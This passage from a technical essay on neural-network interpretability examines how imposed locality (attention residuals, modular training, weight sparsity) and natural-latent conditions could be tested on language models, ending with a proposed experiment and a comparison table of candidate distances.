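A second group of designs lets each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers. In *Attention Residuals*, which the Kimi Team introduced, the input to layer l is a weighted sum, as *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out:

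a_l = Σ_i α_{l,i} v_i,

where v_0 is the embedding and v_i is what layer i produced. The weights α are positive and add up to one. They depend on how well each normalised output matches a query that layer l has learned.

Suppose one layer writes 3 along some direction and the next writes −3. In the plain stream the two cancel, and every later layer reads 0. A layer that weights the first output by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 would instead read 2.4. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that early features are still in the sum but are "no longer individually addressable". *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) likewise says that a later component can use an earlier update only through the states that have absorbed it.

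Equal access in the plain residual stream therefore means that all earlier outputs have equal weight in one sum. A component can pick out an earlier write only if other components have written little to the same directions. Attention Residuals come much closer to making every component adjacent to every other. They have no running sum to separate earlier layers from later ones, so a Markov blanket between layers has to include every earlier output. Each layer adds its output to the blanket, just as each token adds its keys and values to the key-value cache.

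*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) calculates that a simple implementation of direct access to earlier layers would triple the activations stored during training. The model's developers avoid this by recomputing the attention outputs. They also use a version that needs less memory, which adds up outputs in blocks of four transformer layers. Later layers can then read a finished block only as a sum, which restores some of the plain residual stream's limits.

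A model could also limit how many layers back a component can read. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (2026) shows that attention over the last K states of the stream is the same operation as sliding-window attention, with layers in place of tokens.

### Giving neurons a location

*Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced *brain-inspired modular training*. Unlike sliding windows and links between layers, this method gives each neuron within a layer a position in space. Training then penalises every connection by its length times the absolute value of its weight. A connection of weight 0.5 has a penalty of 0.5 if it is one unit long and 2.5 if it is five units long. The method also swaps neurons to shorten connections. *Growing Brains* (2023) explains that without swapping, a network that already worked well would tend to keep its long connections.

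On several maths and machine-learning tasks, this produced modules visible in a drawing of the network, with related neurons close together. *Growing Brains* extended the method to recurrent networks and found that spatial modules and functional modules emerged together. The penalty also tends to remove weak connections, so measuring how much the spatial part contributes would require a control with the same penalty on weights but not on length.

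Transformers can develop maps too. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) placed a language model's units on a two-dimensional sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond similarly while the model learned to predict text. The units formed clusters that responded to recognisable categories of text, and their arrangement resembled that of the human brain's language system. *Topoformer* (2025) instead used local connections between units in a version of BERT, an older language model. Every layer developed spatial organisation, without a significant loss of performance.

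These two approaches create different kinds of distance. A penalty on long connections discourages influence between distant neurons. TopoLM's training objective makes neighbours alike but doesn't stop one side of the sheet from affecting the other, so distance on the sheet is better evidence of how similar two units are than of whether they are independent. Even similarity should be interpreted with care, because if nearby units all carry the same feature, the training objective may have created those copies.

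### Removing most of the connections

Training forces most of the weights in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers to be exactly zero, but these models have no map. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar prediction loss. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

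Weights that are exactly zero remove connections that an ordinary model only weakens. Suppose each neuron reads from five random coordinates of a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and writes to another random five. For about 97.5% of pairs, the first neuron writes to none of the coordinates that the second reads, so the virtual weight between them is exactly zero. The component graph can then have long routes, although normalisation still links the neurons slightly. Rotating the stream would fill in the zeros in the read and write weights, so individual coordinates matter more than in a dense model.

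*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike in the dense models it tested. It also describes the sparse models as retaining only "some" language ability. The 16-fold comparison doesn't measure how much ability they lose, because it matches the models by prediction loss, not by size or training effort.

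### What an imposed distance can prove

In their most informative experiment, Kannekanti and colleagues turned off Mistral's window without changing its weights. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the model found the hidden number in all 59 trials, including at every distance where it had failed before. The sharp limit at 4,096 tokens therefore came from the mask, since the same weights could retrieve the number from further away. With prompts of 16,000 tokens or more, however, the model without a window failed every time, even when the number was near the end. With the window, it still found nearby numbers, perhaps because the window keeps relative positions within the range the model saw in training.

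A model's training may matter as well as its mask. In DeLise and Cromelin's tests, all five models had the same 512-token cache, but the two whose designs include sliding windows passed information along best. Training with a window may have taught them to do this. The models differ in many other ways, though, so DeLise and Cromelin propose training matched models to find out.

A model designed to be local can prove that locality is compatible with a given level of performance, and comparing it with an unrestricted version can show what the restriction causes. Neither result proves that an ordinary transformer is organised in the same way. A small circuit in a weight-sparse model shows that a simple mechanism is enough for a task, but a dense model may solve the task differently.

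"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" partly addresses whether a dense model uses the same mechanisms as a sparse one. It describes sparse models trained alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges*, linear maps that translate between the two models' internal states. Paths that switch between sparse and dense layers still predict text well, so the dense model's layers can use the sparse model's states, but joint training may have shaped the sparse model to make this possible. Showing that the dense model uses the same mechanism would require changing a feature in the sparse model, translating the change through a bridge, and checking that the dense model's behaviour changes as the circuit predicts.

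## Which construction can support a claim of natural abstraction

The theorem about natural latents requires an agreed division into parts but no distance, so anyone can apply it to an ordinary transformer after choosing the parts. These could be successive layers, separated windows of text, the outputs of individual components, or separately trained models. Whatever the division, a candidate feature must meet the same two conditions. It must be recoverable from every part (redundancy), and the parts must be independent once the feature is known (mediation).

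### What a small error costs

Suppose a feature is true of half of all texts, such as whether the story is in the past tense. It leaves a mark in two parts of a model, and each mark is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other. Someone who sees only one mark is left with an uncertainty of

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the error rate. For p = 0.05 this is 0.29 bits. If nothing else connects the two parts, the mediation error is zero. The theorem then guarantees that any other mediator determines the feature to within twice the redundancy error.

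| Error rate in each part | Uncertainty left after seeing one part | Guarantee for any other mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | within 0.16 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | within 0.57 bits |
| 11% | 0.50 bits | within 1.00 bits |

The feature has only one bit of uncertainty to begin with, so at an 11% error rate there is no guarantee. Researchers often read features with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A probe with 89% accuracy would usually count as a success, but on its own it would give no guarantee here.

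Rare features need even more care. A feature present in 1% of texts has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so a probe that always predicts "no" has an error of 0.08 bits. This looks as good as the best row in the table, even though the probe uses no information from the text. The redundancy error therefore means little without comparing it to the feature's entropy.

Larger parts leave less uncertainty. With three independent marks per part instead of one, each with a 5% error rate, the uncertainty would fall from 0.29 to 0.04 bits.

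### Successive layers

Layers are a weak choice of parts, though the most obvious one. In exact arithmetic, at every layer, the state at one position determines the whole text, so every property of the text is redundant across layers. Adding noise removes this technicality but not the underlying problem that the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next.

Suppose 100 independent yes/no features pass unchanged from layer 10 to layer 20. Each can be read perfectly from either layer, so each has a redundancy error of zero. But once you know one of them, the two layers still share the other 99, so its mediation error is 99 bits. Only all 100 together, the entire contents of the stream, form a natural latent, so the test can't single out any one feature.

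Wentworth and Lorell describe when the successive states of a Markov chain have an interesting natural latent. After some number of steps, one component of the state must be unchanged with probability close to 1, while the rest no longer depends on where it started. A gas meets this condition because its dynamics are chaotic. The residual stream has no comparable scrambling, and even very large models have only a hundred or so layers in which it could happen.

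Treating layers as the parts still has some use. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancels some writes to the residual stream, and such features would fail the redundancy condition across a gap of ten layers. The test could therefore separate lasting content from temporary content. However, this would only show how the model's computation is organised, because a feature could last through every layer without mattering to anything far away in the world or the text.

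### Do features persist across layers?

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) expected a feature that activates on a token at one layer to stay active at later layers, as it would if the residual stream simply carried features forward. They tested this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by training a single sparse autoencoder on the stream vectors from every layer of a model.

A feature can be active at several layers across many tokens but at only one layer for any given token. For example, it might be active only at layer 4 for half of the tokens that trigger it and only at layer 8 for the other half. Lawson and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Pythia models. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a typical feature was active was 54–88% of the variance across all features. For a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of that feature's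 total.

This seems to contradict the claim that almost everything is redundant across layers, but the method can miss content that is still there. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features of each vector, and the vectors grow longer with depth, so a write that never changes can drop out of the top 32 because later writes are larger. Lawson and colleagues point to drift in how the model represents things, and perhaps to the growing size of the changes. Using the tuned lens to translate each layer into the last layer's coordinates did not change the overall pattern.

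The definition of redundancy also allows a different reader for each part. A feature represented by a different direction at each layer would still be perfectly redundant, even though an autoencoder shared across layers would fail to recover it.

A *crosscoder* deals with this by using separate weights for each layer. It combines the activations of several layers into one set of features and reconstructs all the layers from that set. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they called a preliminary note. Crosscoder features often appear to span many layers because their output weights are spread evenly. But *fmxcoders* reports that, on average, only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation. So the fact that a feature helps reconstruct a layer is not evidence that it can be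 read from that layer alone, as redundancy requires.

The features in *fmxcoders* that behaved coherently across layers acted as recognisable concept detectors, for example for US states and cities. This is weak evidence that redundancy picks out human concepts, but it is not evidence about mediation.

### Separated windows of text

Distant parts of a long document are more like chunks of gas. One can take two 500-word windows, leave out the several thousand words between them, and look for what a model's states for the two windows have in common. The candidate feature might be the subject, the language or the author's style.

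The model has to read the windows separately. If it reads the whole document at once, attention can carry any detail of the first window into the states of the second, and the detail becomes redundant because the model copied it. With a fresh run for each window, everything the two sets of states share must come from the text.

One can measure redundancy by training a probe to recover the feature from each window's states. Mediation is harder to measure, but one could adapt the method Chen and colleagues used to measure the information shared by two blocks of text. A language model would predict the second window twice, once given only the feature's value and once given the first window as well. The average difference in surprisal estimates how many bits of information about the second window the first adds beyond the feature.

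Verbatim copying would make that number large. Suppose both windows come from an article on one of eight equally likely subjects, which takes 3 bits to specify, and both contain an unusual surname that takes another 20 bits. The subject is redundant, but it leaves 20 of the 23 shared bits unexplained. A summary that mediates between the windows has to include the surname, along with every other name, date, quotation or line of boilerplate that appears in both. A gas has no equivalent of this copying, because nothing in it copies the position of one molecule to the other side of the room.

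This isn't obviously a defect. A repeated surname usually stands for a person, and people are among the objects a theory of abstraction should identify. But the test doesn't distinguish a repeated surname from a repeated copyright notice, which is less interesting.

Using more windows doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are ten, and the surname occurs only in the second and the seventh. A summary must include the name to mediate between those two windows, but then it can't be read from the other eight. Grouping the windows into a first half and a second half, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest for rolls of a die, would put the name in both parts and make it redundant again. But if the name had occurred in the second and third windows, it would appear only in the first half and would no longer count as shared.

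So a single feature such as the subject will rarely be a full natural latent of two passages, but it can still support a weaker claim. By the theorem, a mediator determines every redundant summary, even one that isn't itself a mediator. If the subject can be read from each passage with little error, then any mind whose concepts fully explain the connection between the passages must have the information needed to work out the subject. This doesn't show that the subject explains the whole connection.

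The same weaker claim can be made for layers, but it is nearly worthless there because almost every feature qualifies. The main advantage of text windows over layers is that most features don't qualify. For example, the second window normally gives no information about the first window's fourth word, or about whether the first window's third sentence was a question.

### Component outputs

The outputs of the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small are another possible set of parts. These heads all read the same stream and can't affect one another, so the stream is a perfect mediator. But it is far too large to be a useful summary.

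Redundancy is the harder condition to meet here because every part must carry the feature. A head that attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text produces nearly the same output whatever follows, so including one such head rules out almost any feature. If one kept only the heads that carry the feature, redundancy would hold because of that selection.

A fairer procedure would assign each component to one of two groups by coin toss. If five components each write a feature legibly, it would appear directly in both groups about 94% of the time, whereas a feature that only one component writes never could. How often a feature appears in both groups would therefore be a rough measure of how widely it is duplicated. Mediation would still fail for much the same reason as with layers, since the two groups share a great deal besides any one feature.

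Some features are more widely available than others. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, it measures how a small change to the stream at one position affects the final stream at that position and all later ones, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts. Combining the result with the unembedding gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

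Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time, and most of the model's features lie outside the set. But these directions connect with the weights of earlier and later components more broadly than other directions do, which fits the idea of a common format that many circuits read and write. When the researchers suppressed this content, the model still produced fluent text but did worse at more complex internal reasoning.

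These directions are probably the best candidates for a feature shared among components. The evidence concerns how broadly they connect, and doesn't show that one could recover a feature from each component's output. The set is also biased towards concepts that correspond to a single token. If the average were taken only over positions at least 1,000 tokens later, the method would measure what matters far away in the text.

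### Separately trained models

Two models that read the same text can't usefully serve as the two parts. Each model's states determine the text, so the models share all the information in it and no single feature mediates between them, which is also the problem with layers.

In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, separate models correspond to the observers, Alice and Bob, and the windows of text are the parts that both observe. If the theorem's conditions hold and one model has a natural latent over the windows, the other model's latents determine it, so we can predict agreement between the models and then check for it.

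Real models don't make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but their theorem assumes that the observers assign the same probabilities to what they observe.

They also argue informally that models will tend to learn natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between the parts, so a system with limited bandwidth benefits from using it to predict one part from another. It is also the largest summary that can be recovered from every part, so it is useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. As evidence that models converge in practice, they cite successful merges of separately trained networks and work by Huh and colleagues on similarities between models' representations.

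*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) disputes proposals that all sufficiently capable systems arrive at the same representations of reality. (In biology, an umwelt is the world as a particular animal perceives it.) The natural-latent theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it applies only to observers who already agree on the parts and the predictions.

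Crosscoders can compare two models by learning one set of features for both. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained an ordinary five-layer transformer and a mixture-of-experts model on a billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. They designated some of the crosscoder's features as shared in advance, and the crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. The mixture-of-experts model had significantly fewer unique features than the ordinary one.

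These results are hard to interpret as evidence for natural abstractions. The 87% measures how well all the features together reconstruct both models, not how much the models have in common. Both models also learned from the same text, so they might share patterns specific to it. Counting the features that belong to only one model isn't safe either. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to respond to many unrelated things and to be active unusually often, which makes them difficult to interpret. A more demanding comparison would use models that differ in both training data and architecture.

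### How powerful the reader should be

Each of these tests needs a method for reading the feature from the activations, and a powerful enough method can find almost anything. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind about *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm.

The test uses an *alignment map*, an invertible function that translates a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, replaces a variable's value in the first run with its value from the second, translates the result back into activations, and lets the network finish. The swap succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

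Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different states and that each possible output has some state that leads to it. Under these conditions, the map can work like a lookup table, giving each state whatever values the algorithm needs.

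Their experiments show that this problem occurs in practice. One used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that tracks the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, the swaps succeeded on all held-out examples even in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

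Limiting the map to linear functions thus kept the test informative. Sutter and colleagues describe a "dilemma": networks seem to encode some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map would miss, but there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Flexible maps also have practical limits. On a task that involves judging whether pairs of inputs are equal, none of the maps could make a network appear to store a copy of the first input, and Sutter and colleagues think the map they used was too small.

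Natural latents have a similar weakness, because redundancy requires only that some function, or reader, recovers the feature from each part. A more powerful reader makes redundancy easier to satisfy, while a weaker one makes mediation appear easier to satisfy because it fails to detect information that the parts still share. Someone who used a powerful reader for redundancy and a weak one for mediation could make many features look natural. Using the same reader for both would avoid this, but the theorem's proof doesn't automatically carry over to readers with limited computing power.

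A randomly initialised copy of the model is a useful control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that common quality scores for sparse autoencoders often did not distinguish trained Pythia models from random ones. A random network still passes its input along, so an interpretable feature may reflect the structure of the text more than anything the model has learned. This would be a bigger problem for a claim about the model's concepts than for one about the text.

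A model may not use a feature even if the feature is easy to read. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) separates three questions: whether a compact state is sufficient to predict later behaviour, whether changing that state can control behaviour, and whether the unmodified model routes its computation through it. The third question is about causal mediation, and a feature can satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's statistical condition without being a causal mediator.

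### Agreed parts or a choice of scale

Layers and text windows give very different natural latents for the same model, and the theorem does not determine which to prefer. The choice of parts may therefore need a notion of distance after all.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing from *renormalisation*, which physicists use to work out which details of a system matter at larger scales. Each step averages over the finest details, then adjusts the description so that it predicts the same large-scale measurements. Repeating this gives a series of increasingly coarse descriptions.

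It is clear which atoms in a magnet are neighbours, but Greenspan and colleagues write that "nearby" depends on context in a network. It could mean neighbouring tokens, related items in the data, or inputs that the network treats as similar. They don't expect a single correct scheme, and they mention context length, noise level and the strength of patterns in the activations as possible scales. The best scale, if there is one, may combine several.

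They are still fairly optimistic, because in physics many different schemes lead to the same large-scale theory. But some schemes are better than others. In a standard model of a two-dimensional magnet, removing some of the atoms step by step still describes the rest exactly, but the description is full of long-range interactions. A poor choice of what counts as close in a network could be just as unhelpful.

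Their agenda sets out what a workable method would need:

- a set of features, which may come from inputs, weights, activations or gradients
- a scale, with a cutoff between fine and coarse features
- one or more large-scale quantities to preserve, with a permitted error

From these, the method should produce a smaller set of features, rank them by relevance, and bound how much the discarded ones could matter. Greenspan and colleagues call the goal *separation of scales*, meaning that once you know the coarse description, changes to the fine details can change the chosen quantity only by a small amount.

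This resembles mediation, but it depends on what one wants to predict. A feature may be relevant to the topic of a reply and irrelevant to its grammar. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions don't require choosing what to predict once the parts are fixed, but the abstraction has to account for everything the parts share, including copied surnames. Someone who wanted to predict only the subject of the second window could discard the surname, unless it revealed the subject. The drawback of choosing what to predict is that two people interested in different quantities may end up with different abstractions.

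Greenspan and colleagues present all this as a research programme. They don't claim that neural networks are strictly renormalisable, and they expect rigorous results first in toy models. For now, we can use their approach to look for suitable parts and the natural-latent conditions to check them.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have measured both the mediation error and the redundancy error of a feature inside a language model. The work on autoencoders and crosscoders addresses redundancy, but only indirectly.

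John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, separates the study of physical systems from the study of how minds represent them, and calls the second much more "wide open". He thinks natural latents might apply to a network viewed as a low-level system, but that this wouldn't answer the main question of how the network represents structure in its environment. He would rather work with networks trained on images or video. He and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor based on natural latents inside an image generator, but it didn't work very well.

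A first test on a language model could be fairly simple:

1. Begin with artificial text that has a known natural latent, such as two long runs of tosses of the same biased coin. The bias mediates exactly, so any failure must come from the model or the reader.
2. Move on to two distant windows of real documents, and run the model on each separately.
3. Measure how much uncertainty about the feature remains after reading each window, and compare it with the feature's entropy.
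4. Estimate how much the first window still helps to predict the second once the feature is known, using a reader of the same strength.
5. Repeat the measurements on a model with random weights, and then check whether a second trained model contains the same feature.

The last step needs a model trained on different text, or agreement might show only that both models had read the same things.

The table compares the four candidate distances with the three divisions that don't involve one.

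| Candidate | Is it a metric? | What it depends on | Which theorem applies | What claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer gap | Yes for layers, no for components | The architecture | Telephone and Lightcone Theorems, if one adds noise | The feature lasts through much of the computation |
| Token gap | Yes | The text and how it is split into tokens | Telephone Theorem if memory has a fixed size; Lightcone Theorem if every layer has a limited window and one adds noise | The feature carries information between distant passages |
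| Attention paths | No, they run one way | The weights, the prompt, the choice of nodes and the tracing method | None directly | The model used this route on this prompt |
| Subspaces of the stream | No, coupling violates the triangle inequality | The weights and the choice of inner product | None directly | These components can pass the feature between them |
| Separated text windows | Not a distance | The windows' length and position, and the reader | Mediator determines redundant summary | Any mind that fully explains what the windows share has the information to work out the feature |
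| Component outputs | Not a distance | Which components one includes, and how one groups them | The same theorem, but few features are redundant | Many components carry the feature |
| Separately trained models | Not a distance | The training data, the architectures and the map between models | The same theorem, with the models as observers | The feature isn't peculiar to one model |
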